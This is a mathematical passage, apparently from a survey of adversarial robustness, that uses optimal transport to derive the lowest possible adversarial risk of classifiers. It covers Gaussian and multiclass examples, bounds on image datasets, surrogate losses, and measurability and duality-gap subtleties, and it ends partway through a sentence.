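$$R_\epsilon \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(1 - \pi\big(d(X,X') > 2\epsilon\big)\Big).$$

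This holds for every classifier and every coupling. The best bound comes from the coupling with the fewest pairs more than $2\epsilon$ apart, which is the optimal plan when moving a unit of mass costs 1 if the distance exceeds $2\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Let $D_\epsilon(P_0,P_1)$ be the optimal transport cost. The bound is exact, so the lowest adversarial risk over all classifiers is

$$R^*_\epsilon = \tfrac12\big(1 - D_\epsilon(P_0,P_1)\big).$$

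At $\epsilon = 0$, the transport cost is the total variation distance, and the formula gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible without an adversary.

### Strassen's theorem

To prove that classifiers can come arbitrarily close to the bound, we need the dual problem. For this ground cost, Kantorovich duality becomes Strassen's theorem:

$$D_\epsilon(P_0,P_1) = \sup_{A \text{ closed}} \big\{ P_1(A) - P_0(A^{2\epsilon}) \big\},$$

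where $A^{2\epsilon}$ is the set of points at distance at most $2\epsilon$ from $A$.

The contractor now carries mass from class 0 to class 1. The contractor charges 1 for delivery to any point in $A$, pays the owner 1 for mass collected within $2\epsilon$ of $A$, and sets all other prices to zero. If a route into $A$ is longer than $2\epsilon$, its ground cost is 1, so the delivery charge does not exceed it. A shorter route starts in $A^{2\epsilon}$, so the payment cancels the charge.

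The contractor cannot earn more with fractional prices than with prices of 0 or 1. Since the ground cost lies between 0 and 1, we need only consider delivery charges and collection payments in that range. Suppose we pick a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and round every charge or payment to 1 if it exceeds $t$ and to 0 otherwise. On a free route the payment is at least as large as the charge, and rounding preserves that order. The average income over all thresholds equals the original income, so at least one threshold gives an income no lower than the original.

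Now turn $A$ into a classifier that answers 1 within distance $\epsilon$ of $A$ and 0 elsewhere. An adversary cannot make it err on a class 1 input in $A$, because every allowed move stays in the region with answer 1. Nor can the adversary make it err on a class 0 input unless that input lies within $2\epsilon$ of $A$. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12\big(1 - P_1(A) + P_0(A^{2\epsilon})\big),$$

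and a nearly optimal $A$ brings this as close as we like to $\tfrac12(1 - D_\epsilon)$.

Conversely, every classifier gives admissible prices. The contractor charges 1 for delivery to class 1 inputs on which the adversary cannot cause an error, and pays 1 for collection of class 0 inputs on which the adversary can cause one. The contractor's income is then $(1 - v_1) - v_0$, which is one minus twice the adversarial risk. Finding the most robust classifier is therefore the same as solving the dual transport problem, with the decision region as the dual function. Bhagoji and colleagues based their proof on this correspondence. A few months later, Pydi and Jog published a shorter proof that starts from Strassen's theorem.

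Pydi and Jog also derive two links to Wasserstein distances. No classifier can beat random guessing exactly when $W_\infty(P_0,P_1) \le 2\epsilon$. And by Markov's inequality,

$$R^*_\epsilon \ge \tfrac12\left[1 - \left(\frac{W_p(P_0,P_1)}{2\epsilon}\right)^p\right],$$

although this bound is often too weak to use.

### Gaussian classes

Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be Gaussians on the real line with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the transport cost per unit of mass is 0 for distances up to 1 and 1 for longer distances. Shifting $P_0$ to the right by 1 gives a Gaussian with mean 1, whose density overlaps that of $P_1$ in an area of 0.617. This much mass can therefore move from $P_0$ to $P_1$ at zero cost. The remaining mass gives a total cost of 0.383, so no classifier can have an adversarial risk below $\tfrac12(1 - 0.383) = 0.309$.

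A threshold at 1 achieves this. The adversary can push a class 0 input over the threshold if it starts above 0.5, which happens with probability 0.309, and by symmetry the probability is the same for class 1. The classifier's risk therefore equals the lower bound given by the coupling, so both are optimal.

| $\epsilon$ | Mass that moves for free | $D_\epsilon$ | Lowest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
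| 0 | 0.317 | 0.683 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The plan that preserves the order of the points is optimal for every $W_p$, but it moves all the mass by exactly 2, so at $\epsilon = 0.5$ its cost is 1 and it gives a lower bound of zero. Every $W_p$ between these Gaussians equals 2, so the bound from $W_p$ is never positive for $\epsilon \le 1$, even though the true risk reaches 0.5 by $\epsilon = 1$.

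For larger budgets, the threshold classifier has a higher adversarial risk than a classifier that always gives the same answer. At $\epsilon = 1.5$, the risks are 0.691 and 0.5, respectively.

The same threshold is optimal with and without an adversary up to $\epsilon = 1$, which is not typical. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that a linear classifier is optimal for two Gaussians with the same covariance in any dimension, but its direction can depend on the budget. For example, suppose the classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the features are independent with variance 1. In the first class, one feature has a mean of 1 and a hundred others have a mean of 0.1. An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.1 can cancel the difference between the classes in those hundred features, so the most robust classifier ignores them.

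| Classifier | Error without an attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary, uses all features | 0.079 | 0.262 |
| Most robust, uses only the strong feature | 0.159 | 0.184 |

The weak features halve the error when nobody attacks. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness here comes from the data and the adversary's norm, so better training can't remove it.

### Why the formula needs midpoints

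Suppose a space has only two points, 1.5 apart, with one class at each, and $\epsilon = 1$. The adversary can't move an example from one point to the other, so the classifier that labels both points correctly has an adversarial risk of 0. But 1.5 is less than $2\epsilon$, so the transport cost is 0 and the formula gives 0.5.

The error is in the lower bound, which assumed that the adversary can move two inputs to a common point whenever they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. This is true in spaces with the midpoint property, such as normed vector spaces, where any two points have another point halfway between them. The construction of a classifier from $A$ uses only the triangle inequality, so without midpoints the formula can overstate the lowest risk but never understate it.

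Pydi and Jog (2022) state the theorem too broadly, because they claim the formula for all Polish spaces, which include this two-point space. Their proof replaces an expansion by $2\epsilon$ with two successive expansions by $\epsilon$. In the two-point space, an expansion by 2 reaches the other point, but two successive expansions by 1 do not. They introduce the midpoint property only for their later results.

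Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the cost to 1 when no point is within the adversary's reach from both inputs, and to 0 otherwise. In the two-point space, this correctly gives a cost of 1 and a risk of 0. Their theorem covers Polish spaces and quite general sets of allowed moves, and it shows that some classifier attains the minimum. The change matters for discrete data, though the original formula does not always need exact midpoints. If inputs are strings of bits and the adversary may flip up to $k$ of them, any two strings that differ in at most $2k$ places have a string within reach of both. The original formula is then correct, even though strings that differ in an odd number of places have no midpoint.

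### Unequal class weights

When the classes are equally likely, $\tfrac12(1 - D_\epsilon)$ is the largest amount of probability that can be paired across the classes within a distance of $2\epsilon$. The same description works for unequal weights. Let class 0 have weight $w_0$ and class 1 a smaller weight $w_1$. Pydi and Jog generalise Strassen's theorem to distributions with different total masses and obtain

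$$R^*_\epsilon = w_1\Big(1 - \inf_{q} D_\epsilon(q, P_1)\Big),$$

where $q$ ranges over the probability distributions with $w_1 q \le w_0 P_0$. The plan must pair all of the rarer class but may choose which part of the commoner class to use. The risk never exceeds $w_1$, because a classifier can always answer 0.

When the two one-dimensional Gaussians have weights of 75% and 25%, the lowest possible risk is 0.127 without an adversary, 0.223 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 0.25 at $\epsilon = 1$. Always predicting the more common class gives a risk of 0.25, so at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the best classifier is only slightly better than one that ignores the input.

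The theory of optimal partial transport covers problems that leave some mass unmatched. Kim and Kwon (2026) use it in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* to study an adversary who incurs a transport cost. They show that, under conditions on the cost, the most robust binary classifier is unique when the class distributions have densities and connected supports. They also prove central limit theorems for the lowest risk.

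### The game between classifier and adversary

So far the adversary has known the classifier before choosing an attack. Suppose instead that the adversary must first announce how the inputs of each class will move. This replaces $P_0$ and $P_1$ by distributions $P_0'$ and $P_1'$, each within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The best reply is the Bayes classifier for the new pair. When the two classes have equal weight, its error is $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0', P_1')\right)$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, so the adversary wants to make this distance as small as possible.

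An optimal coupling for $D_\epsilon$ shows how. Move the two inputs of each pair to their midpoint if they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and leave all other pairs alone. The new distributions then differ by at most $D_\epsilon$ in total variation, so the best reply still has an error of at least $R^*_\epsilon$. The adversary loses nothing by going first:

$$\sup_{P_0',\,P_1'} \; \inf_{A} \; \tfrac12\big(P_0'(A) + P_1'(A^c)\big) \;=\; \inf_{A} \; \sup_{P_0',\,P_1'} \; \tfrac12\big(P_0'(A) + P_1'(A^c)\big),$$

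where $A$ is the region in which the classifier answers 1 and $A^c$ is its complement.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. For the Gaussians with means 0 and 2 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the adversary shifts the means to 0.5 and 1.5, and the classifier puts its threshold at 1. No other attack within the budget causes a higher error at this threshold, and no other classifier has a lower error on the shifted classes.

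Pydi and Jog prove that a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises, exists in Euclidean space for all class distributions and weights. Their proof adapts a theory of robust hypothesis tests that Peter Huber and Volker Strassen published in 1973. In other Polish spaces with midpoints, the order of play still makes no difference, but Pydi and Jog guarantee only approximate equilibria. Rafael Pinot and colleagues had reported in 2020 that no pure equilibrium exists, but their adversary is penalised for moving inputs instead of being held to a fixed limit.

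*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness (2020)* derives related formulas and, based on them, recommends ordinary training on adversarially augmented data instead of adversarial training on the original data. The equilibrium supports part of this advice, since the most robust classifier is also a best reply to the worst pair of distributions. But other best replies may be far less robust. At $\epsilon = 1$, for example, the adversary can make the two Gaussian classes identical. Every classifier then has an error of 0.5 on the augmented data, including one that answers 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, and so misclassifies most of the original inputs.

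### More than two classes

With three classes, the transport costs between pairs of classes no longer determine the lowest risk. Put three equally likely classes on the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane, one point each, and let $\epsilon = 1$. If the sides are 1.7 long, the adversary can move every corner to the centre, where the classifier can be right about only one class, so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the sides are 1.9 long, the adversary can't reach the centre but can still move any two corners to the midpoint between them, and a classifier can get the risk down to 1/2. $D_\epsilon$ is zero for every pair of classes in both triangles.

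It has to randomise to do so. At any point reachable from two corners, it picks one of the two classes with equal probability, so it is right at least half the time for each class. Any two corners share such a point, so a deterministic classifier can protect only one corner, and its risk is 2/3. With two classes, randomising brings no such gain, as Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain for finite datasets in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*.

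García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, reformulate the problem for any number of classes in two equivalent ways, one of which is a generalised barycentre problem. Once the adversary has moved the inputs, the best classifier chooses the class with the most mass at each location, so its accuracy is the sum of these largest masses. The adversary tries to reduce that sum by moving mass from different classes to the same locations. In the larger triangle, each corner sends half of its mass of 1/3 to each of its two meeting points. Each of the three meeting points then receives 1/6 from each of two classes, and the classifier can get only one of the two right, for a total accuracy of 1/2.

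The other formulation is multimarginal optimal transport, in which a coupling joins inputs from all $K$ classes at once rather than from only two. The cost depends on which of these inputs the adversary can move to the same point. Solving either problem and its dual yields the most robust classifier and the best attack.

For a finite dataset, Dai and colleagues write a linear program whose variables $q_v$ are the probabilities of classifying each example $v$ correctly under attack. Whenever an attacker could move examples from different classes to the same point, their probabilities must sum to at most 1. The program maximises the average of the $q_v$, and its dual describes the adversary's strategy. The number of possible constraints grows as the product of the class sizes, so they keep only those for pairs, triples or groups of four. Dropping constraints can only raise the computed accuracy,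 so the result is still a lower bound on the error. Finding the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard, but they calculate an upper bound on its error, which is also an upper bound on the lowest error any classifier can reach.

### What the bounds are on image datasets

For two classes with $n$ images each, finding the lowest adversarial risk is a matching problem. Two images from opposite classes are connected if they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and the problem is to find the largest number of connected pairs that have no image in common. Each of these pairs forces one error. If 2,000 images per class contain 400 such pairs, no classifier can have an adversarial risk below 400/4,000, or 10%, on these images.

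Bhagoji and colleagues did this with 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, measuring distance in the Euclidean norm. They also trained networks on the same data to resist attacks. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Reducing the optimal classifier to guessing takes a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two, so the networks failed at the smallest budget on the dataset whose classes are farthest apart. In the maximum norm, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were not very informative.

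Pydi and Jog compared classes 3 and 5 in the same three datasets and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For CIFAR-10, the bound is zero even for perturbations of up to 40/255 in the maximum norm, five times the limit in the RobustBench tests described earlier. Dai and colleagues computed bounds for all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the full training sets, and compared them with the best published models with certified robustness.

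| Data | Norm | Budget | Lowest possible error on the data | Error of best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 5 | Maximum | 40/255 | 0 | |
| CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 5 | Euclidean | 3 | 0 | |
| The same with Gaussian noise | Euclidean | 3 | at least 0.25 | |
| MNIST, ten classes | Euclidean | 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, ten classes | Euclidean | 2.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Euclidean | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
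| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Euclidean | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The ten-class bounds are probably close to exact at these budgets. The upper and lower bounds nearly coincide until the budget reaches about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, about 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four have a common reachable point, but including them did not change the bound. The comparison with certified models overstates the gap somewhat, because certified error also includes images on which no attack can succeed but the method could not prove this.

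An experiment with three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships) avoids this complication. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on 1,000 images per class with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. At a budget where the optimal error is close to zero, the network's error stayed around 0.6, compared with 0.67 for random guessing.

#### From the sample to the population

An empirical bound applies only to the images used to compute it. If it is zero, some classifier labels all of them correctly under every allowed attack, so a network's failure on its own training data must come from its architecture or its training. But such a classifier may have memorised the images, and the bound doesn't measure how well it would do on new ones.

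The empirical bound can be zero even when the population allows no robust classifier. Suppose both classes have the same standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. No classifier can then have an error below 0.5, even without an adversary. But in samples of 2,000 per class, all pairs will almost certainly be more than 70 apart, so the empirical bound at a budget of 3 is zero.

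Apart from sampling noise, a positive lower bound computed on a random sample is also a lower bound for the population. For any fixed classifier, the adversarial risk on the sample equals, on average, the adversarial risk on the population. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the population does, so the empirical optimum is on average no higher than the population optimum.

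Pydi and Jog tried to avoid uninformative bounds of zero by replacing each image with a Gaussian centred on it. They paired the images optimally and then used the exact solution for two Gaussians within each pair. This gave the bound of 0.25 in the table when the standard deviation was half the mean distance between images of opposite classes. Two images at the mean distance then become Gaussians two standard deviations apart, as in the one-dimensional example, where the lowest error is 0.159 before any attack. The 0.25 bound is valid for images with this much noise but gives little information about clean photographs.

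### Surrogate losses

Networks are trained to minimise a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, because the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient methods no direction to follow. For losses that are convex in the input, Pydi and Jog show that the lowest adversarial risk exceeds the lowest ordinary risk by at least $\epsilon$ times the smallest average gradient norm of any model. The Lipschitz bound limits the increase to $\epsilon L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant for the model with the lowest ordinary risk. These bounds were not particularly tight in their experiments.

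Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed proved an exact result for binary classification in 2022. Let the classifier assign a real score $f(x)$ and answer 1 when the score is positive. Its loss is $\varphi(f(x))$ for label 1 and $\varphi(-f(x))$ for label 0, where $\varphi$ is non-negative, lower semicontinuous and non-increasing, and tends to zero for large scores. For equally likely classes in Euclidean space, they showed that

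$$\inf_f \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[\sup_{x'} \varphi(f(x'))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\sup_{x'} \varphi(-f(x'))\big]\Big) = \sup_{P_0',\,P_1'} \inf_f \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_1'}[\varphi(f)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_0'}[\varphi(-f)]\Big),$$

where each $x'$ ranges over the points within $\epsilon$ of the input, and $P_0'$ and $P_1'$ over the $W_\infty$ balls of radius $\epsilon$. Some score function attains the minimum on the left, provided that infinite scores are allowed, and some pair of distributions attains the maximum on the right. The theorem covers unequal weights as well. So the order of play makes no difference for these losses either, and $\varphi$ need not be convex.

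A low surrogate risk does not guarantee a low adversarial error, though. Suppose class 0 is at 0 and class 1 is at 2 on the real line, with $\epsilon = 1$, so that the adversary can move both to 1. For a convex $\varphi$, the average of $\varphi(f(1))$ and $\varphi(-f(1))$ is at least $\varphi(0)$, so the minimum surrogate risk is $\varphi(0)$, which a score of zero everywhere achieves. A classifier that gives every point above 1 a score of $-0.001$ and every other point a score of $0.001$ has a surrogate risk of $\varphi(-0.001)$, almost the minimum, but it gets both classes wrong even without an attack. Always predicting the same class achieves the lowest possible adversarial risk, 0.5.

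Without an adversary, this can't happen with the usual convex losses. Tiny scores of the wrong sign are nearly optimal only where both labels are about equally likely, and the wrong sign adds little error there. In 2023, Frank and Niles-Weed characterised the losses for which driving the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum always drives the adversarial error to its minimum too. These are the losses for which some score $s$ makes the average of $\varphi(s)$ and $\varphi(-s)$ smaller than $\varphi(0)$, which rules out every convex loss. The ramp loss, which equals 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at a score of 1 and stays there, meets this condition. In the example, a score of 1 everywhere gives a ramp risk of 0.5, while tiny scores give a risk close to 1.

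## Measurability: when the worst case is well defined

Adversarial risk is the expected value of a supremum, and so is the data-dependent term in the dual formula for worst-case risk. An expected value is defined only for a measurable function, but the supremum of a measurable loss over uncountably many points need not be measurable. According to Pydi and Jog, some theoretical work on adversarial risk has incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions because it neglects this problem.

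### Why a supremum causes trouble

For a non-negative function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(X)] = \int_0^\infty P\big(f(X) > t\big)\,dt,$$

so the expectation requires a probability for each set $\{x : f(x) > t\}$. Not every set has one. Under the usual axioms of set theory, no notion of length on the real line covers all subsets, ignores shifts and adds up over countably many disjoint pieces. Probability theory therefore works with the Borel sets, the smallest collection that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. A function is Borel measurable if $\{f > t\}$ is a Borel set for every $t$.

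The supremum of countably many Borel functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ is Borel, because the set where it exceeds $t$ is the countable union of the Borel sets where each $f_n$ exceeds $t$. This argument fails for uncountably many functions. Let $N$ be a subset of $[0,1]$ that is not Lebesgue measurable, and for each $a$ in $N$ let $f_a$ be 1 at $a$ and 0 elsewhere. Every $f_a$ is Borel, but their supremum is 1 on $N$ and 0 elsewhere, so it has no expectation under the uniform distribution.

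If an adversary can move an input by up to $\epsilon$, the supremum of the loss exceeds $t$ at $x$ exactly when some point within $\epsilon$ of $x$ has a loss above $t$. The set where the supremum exceeds $t$ is therefore the $\epsilon$-expansion of the set where the loss exceeds $t$. In Euclidean space, the expansion of an open set is open and the expansion of a closed set is closed, so the supremum is measurable when the loss is continuous. It is less obvious whether the expansion of a general Borel set is measurable.

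### A Borel region with a non-Borel expansion

Pydi and Jog construct a counterexample from the fact that some Borel subsets $S$ of the square $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^2$ have a projection $S_1$ onto the first coordinate that is not Borel. Henri Lebesgue believed in 1905 that he had proved that projections of Borel sets are always Borel, and Mikhail Suslin found the mistake about a decade later.

The map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1, x_2, \sqrt{\epsilon^2 - x_2^2})$ bends the square into half a cylinder of radius $\epsilon$ around the first axis. The image $A$ of $S$ under this map is a Borel set in three-dimensional space. Each point of $A$ is exactly $\epsilon$ away from the point on the axis with the same first coordinate, and farther from every other point on the axis. So $(x_1, 0, 0)$ belongs to the expansion of $A$ exactly when $x_1$ is in $S_1$. If the expansion were Borel, its intersection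 with the axis would be Borel too, and so would $S_1$.

A classifier that outputs 1 on $A$ thus has a Borel measurable 0-1 loss, but its adversarial loss is not Borel measurable. Pydi and Jog state the result for all Polish spaces, but it fails on the real line, where every expansion is a union of intervals of positive length. The interiors of these intervals form an open set, and the expansion contains at most countably many points outside it, so the expansion is Borel.

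### Analytic and universally measurable sets

The remedy is to give probabilities to more sets. A set is analytic if it is a continuous image of a Borel subset of a Polish space. Every Borel set is analytic, and so is every projection of a Borel set, including $S_1$.

A set $B$ is universally measurable if, for every finite Borel measure $P$, there are Borel sets $B_-$ and $B_+$ with

$$B_- \subseteq B \subseteq B_+ \quad\text{and}\quad P(B_-) = P(B_+).$$

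The common value is then the only reasonable choice for $P(B)$. The two Borel sets may depend on $P$. Equivalently, $B$ is universally measurable if it belongs to the completion of every $P$, where the completion adds to the Borel sets all subsets of Borel sets with probability zero. By a classical theorem, all analytic sets are universally measurable.

Universal measurability is enough to define adversarial risk, as *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) shows. For a Borel region $A$ in a Polish space, the pairs $(x,a)$ with $a \in A$ and $d(x,a) \le \epsilon$ form a Borel set in the product space. The projection of this set onto $x$ is the expansion of $A$, so the expansion is analytic and has a probability under every distribution.

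Pydi and Jog reach the same conclusion and extend it to general losses. They call a loss upper semi-analytic if the set where it exceeds $t$ is analytic for every $t$. All Borel measurable losses have this property, and taking the supremum over $\epsilon$-balls preserves it.

### Inputs with a density

In Euclidean space, a different argument works whenever the inputs have a density. The expansion of $A$ lies between the open expansion, which contains the points at distance less than $\epsilon$ from $A$, and the closed expansion, which contains those at distance at most $\epsilon$. The open and closed expansions are Borel for any $A$, and they differ only by the set $E$ of points at distance exactly $\epsilon$ from $A$.

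Pydi and Jog show that $E$ is porous, meaning that it has holes of proportional size at every small scale. Let $e$ be a point in $E$ and let $r \le \epsilon$ be a radius. Some point $a$ of $A$ is less than $\epsilon + r/4$ away from $e$. Let $p$ be the point at distance $r/2$ from $e$ in the direction of $a$. Then $p$ is less than $\epsilon - r/4$ from $a$, so every point within $r/4$ of $p$ is less than $\epsilon$ from $A$ and lies outside $E$. The ball of radius $r$ around $e$ therefore contains a ball of radius $r/4$ that is disjoint from $E$.

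$E$ therefore has volume zero. By Lebesgue's density theorem, a set of positive volume fills almost all of any sufficiently small ball around almost every one of its points, but in $d$ dimensions $E$ fills at most a fraction $1 - 4^{-d}$ of such a ball. The ordinary expansion is then Lebesgue measurable, meaning it belongs to the completion of the Borel sets under ordinary volume. Under a distribution with a density, the three expansions have the same probability, so it doesn't matter whether the adversary's limit is "at most $\epsilon$" or "less than $\epsilon$".

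Pydi and Jog apply this to regions $A$ that are only Lebesgue measurable. The probability of such a region may be undefined under a distribution without a density. Even if the original inputs have a density, the $W_\infty$ ball around their distribution contains distributions that don't, because an adversary can move a whole patch of inputs onto a surface or a single point. The expected supremum is still well defined in this case, but the worst case over the full ball is guaranteed to be well defined only if $A$ is universally measurable, as Borel sets are.

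### The interchangeability principle

The proof of the dual formula moves a supremum inside an expectation. Zhang and colleagues isolate the condition that permits this and call it the interchangeability principle. Write $\phi(x,z) = \ell(z) - \lambda c(x,z)$ for the loss at $z$ minus the penalty for moving there from $x$. The principle requires that $\sup_z \phi(x,z)$ be measurable in $x$ for the completion of $P$, and that

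$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_z \phi(X,z)\Big] = \sup_{\pi \,:\, X \sim P} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(X,Y)\big].$$

On the left, the opponent picks the best destination for each starting point separately, while on the right it must combine these choices into one joint distribution.

The principle is also necessary: the dual formula holds at every budget $\rho$ only if the principle holds for every $\lambda$. The worst-case risk is always the minimum over $\lambda$ of $\lambda\rho$ plus the right-hand side of the equation. If the left-hand side gives the same minimum at every budget, the two sides have the same Legendre transform. Both sides are convex and lower semicontinuous in $\lambda$, so they are determined by that transform and must be equal.

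#### Projection and selection

Zhang and colleagues split the principle into two conditions on the space and the nominal distribution $P$. One of them, measurable projection, requires that projecting any measurable set of pairs $(x,z)$ onto $x$ gives a set that is measurable for the completion of $P$. The supremum of $\phi$ over $z$ is then measurable, because the set of points $x$ where it exceeds $t$ is the projection of the set of pairs where $\phi$ exceeds $t$.

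Suppose the opponent can move each $x$ to any point in a non-empty set of permitted destinations, and the permitted pairs $(x, x')$ form a measurable set. Weak measurable selection requires a joint distribution that has first marginal $P$ and puts all its mass on permitted pairs. The usual, stronger condition requires a measurable map that assigns one permitted destination to each $x$. The weak version also allows random destinations, so it corresponds to the Markov kernels in the definitions of adversarial risk, while the strong version corresponds to transport maps.

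Both conditions need to hold only for sets of pairs that contain $(z,z)$ whenever they contain $(x,z)$. This restriction arises because the ground cost of staying at $z$ is zero, so $\phi(z,z)$ is never below $\phi(x,z)$.

To derive the principle from the two conditions, we sort the starting points into bands by the value of the supremum. In the band where it lies between $k\delta$ and $(k+1)\delta$, we allow only destinations with $\phi(x,z) > k\delta$. The selection condition gives a joint distribution for each band, and together these give a plan whose expected value is within $\delta$ of the left-hand side. Where the supremum is infinite, we instead allow only destinations where $\phi$ exceeds some large number. Conversely, applying the principle to a function that is 1 on a set of pairs and 0 elsewhere gives the projection condition, and applying it to one that is 0 on allowed pairs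 and $-\infty$ elsewhere gives the selection condition.

#### Where the conditions hold

Both conditions hold automatically for a finite dataset. Everything outside the $n$ data points has probability zero, so the completion of $P$ contains every subset of the space. Selection requires choosing only $n$ destinations. The expectation in the dual formula is a finite sum, which is well defined however the loss behaves between the data points.

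For other nominal distributions, classical theorems establish both conditions on Polish spaces. The conditions also hold on Suslin spaces, which are the Hausdorff spaces that are continuous images of Borel subsets of Polish spaces.

When the ground cost is a power of a distance, measurability has a more direct proof. For fixed $z$, the function $\ell(z) - \lambda\, d(x,z)^p$ is continuous in $x$, however irregular $\ell$ is, so its supremum over $z$ is lower semicontinuous and hence Borel measurable. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove the principle on any metric space where compact sets contain all but an arbitrarily small part of the nominal mass. They cover such a compact set with finitely many small cells and send each cell to a single destination.

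The half-cylinder region $A$ shows the difference between an average budget and a pointwise one. If the loss is 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, and the ground cost is the distance, the robust surrogate loss is

$$\ell_\lambda(x) = \max\big(1 - \lambda\, d(x,A),\, 0\big).$$

This is continuous because it depends only on the distance from $x$ to $A$. Under a pointwise budget, a point at distance exactly $\epsilon$ from $A$ belongs to the expansion only if some point of $A$ attains that distance, and the non-Borel part of the expansion consists of points at exactly this distance. The continuity argument doesn't apply because the penalty for a move jumps from zero to infinity at length $\epsilon$.

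### A gap in Kantorovich duality

Duality can also fail when every function is Borel measurable and every expectation exists. Let $P$ and $Q$ both be uniform on $[0,1]$, with ground cost

$$c(x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y < x, \\ 1 & \text{if } y = x, \\ \infty & \text{if } y > x. \end{cases}$$

Moving mass to the left has cost 0, leaving it in place has cost 1 per unit, and moving it to the right is impossible. The example is essentially from a 1984 paper by Hans Kellerer, and *A General Duality Theorem for the Monge–Kantorovich Transport Problem* (Beiglböck, Leonard and Schachermayer, 2009) simplifies it.

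A plan with finite cost never moves mass to the right. Since $P$ and $Q$ have the same mean, it can't move any mass to the left either. All the mass must stay where it is, so the minimum cost is 1.

The contractor charges $f(x)$ for collection and $g(y)$ for delivery. Let $D$ be the set of points where $f(x) + g(x) > 0$. For each $x$ in $D$, the open interval from $-g(x)$ to $f(x)$ has positive length. If $y < x$ are both in $D$, then $f(x) \le -g(y)$ because transport from $x$ to $y$ is free, so the interval for $x$ lies below the interval for $y$. The intervals are therefore disjoint and each contains a different rational number, so $D$ is countable and has measure zero. The contractor's income is the average of $f(x) + g(x)$ over $[0,1]$, so it is at most 0. Setting both prices to zero gives an income of exactly 0, so the dual value is 0, while the primal value is 1.

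There would be no gap with finitely many points. Suppose the interval is replaced by the points $1, \dots, n$, each with mass $1/n$. The prices $f(i) = 1 - i$ and $g(j) = j$ satisfy every constraint, because $1 + j - i \le 0$ whenever $j < i$, and they give a dual value of exactly 1. The collection price $f$ has to drop by 1 at every point. On a continuum it would need uncountably many such drops, which no real-valued function can have.

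#### What closes the gap

The cost is not lower semicontinuous, because it is 0 as $y$ increases to $x$ but jumps to 1 at $y = x$. Changing the cost on the diagonal to 0 makes it lower semicontinuous, and both values are then 0.

Beiglböck and colleagues instead change the primal problem. If a plan may leave out a small fraction $\delta$ of the mass, it can shift the interval $[\delta,1]$ to $[0,1-\delta]$ at zero cost. Moving the remaining mass from $[0,\delta]$ to $[1-\delta,1]$ would have infinite cost, but the relaxed problem doesn't require it. The relaxed minimum therefore stays at 0 as $\delta$ tends to zero, which matches the dual value. They prove that for every non-negative Borel cost on Polish spaces, including costs with infinite values, the dual value equals the limit of the relaxed problem's optimal value as $\delta$ tends to zero.

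This also explains why there is no duality gap when the cost is Borel and bounded. If no move costs more than $M$, a partial plan that leaves mass $\delta$ untransported can be completed at an extra cost of at most $\delta M$, which tends to zero with $\delta$. Kellerer proved duality for bounded Borel costs and for lower semicontinuous ones. Beiglböck and Schachermayer extended the bounded case to Borel costs that are finite for almost every pair $(x,y)$ drawn independently from $P$ and $Q$, provided that some plan has finite cost. The example fails the first of these conditions, because half of all such pairs have infinite cost.

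| Ground cost (Borel, non-negative, some finite-cost plan) | Duality gap | Optimal plan | Optimal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower semicontinuous | None | Always exists | May not exist if the cost is infinite on a large set |
| Finite for almost every independent pair | None | May not exist | Always exist, but may lack finite expectations |
| Infinite on a large set and not lower semicontinuous | Possible | May not exist | May not exist |

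Equal primal and dual values therefore guarantee neither an optimal plan nor optimal prices. *A generalized dual maximizer for the Monge–Kantorovich transport problem* (2010) discusses a lower semicontinuous cost function for which measurable prices have dual values arbitrarily close to the minimum transport cost, but none attain it. Relaxing the dual to allow more price functions does not always close a duality gap either, and *On the Duality Theory for the Monge–Kantorovich Transport Problem* (2009) constructs a Borel cost function for which a gap remains.

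### A gap under a limit on every move

The same kind of jump explains why the worst-case risk over a $W_\infty$ ball can differ from the expected supremum. In the example mentioned earlier, the data are uniform on the left edge of the unit square and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. For two different points, Zhang and colleagues set

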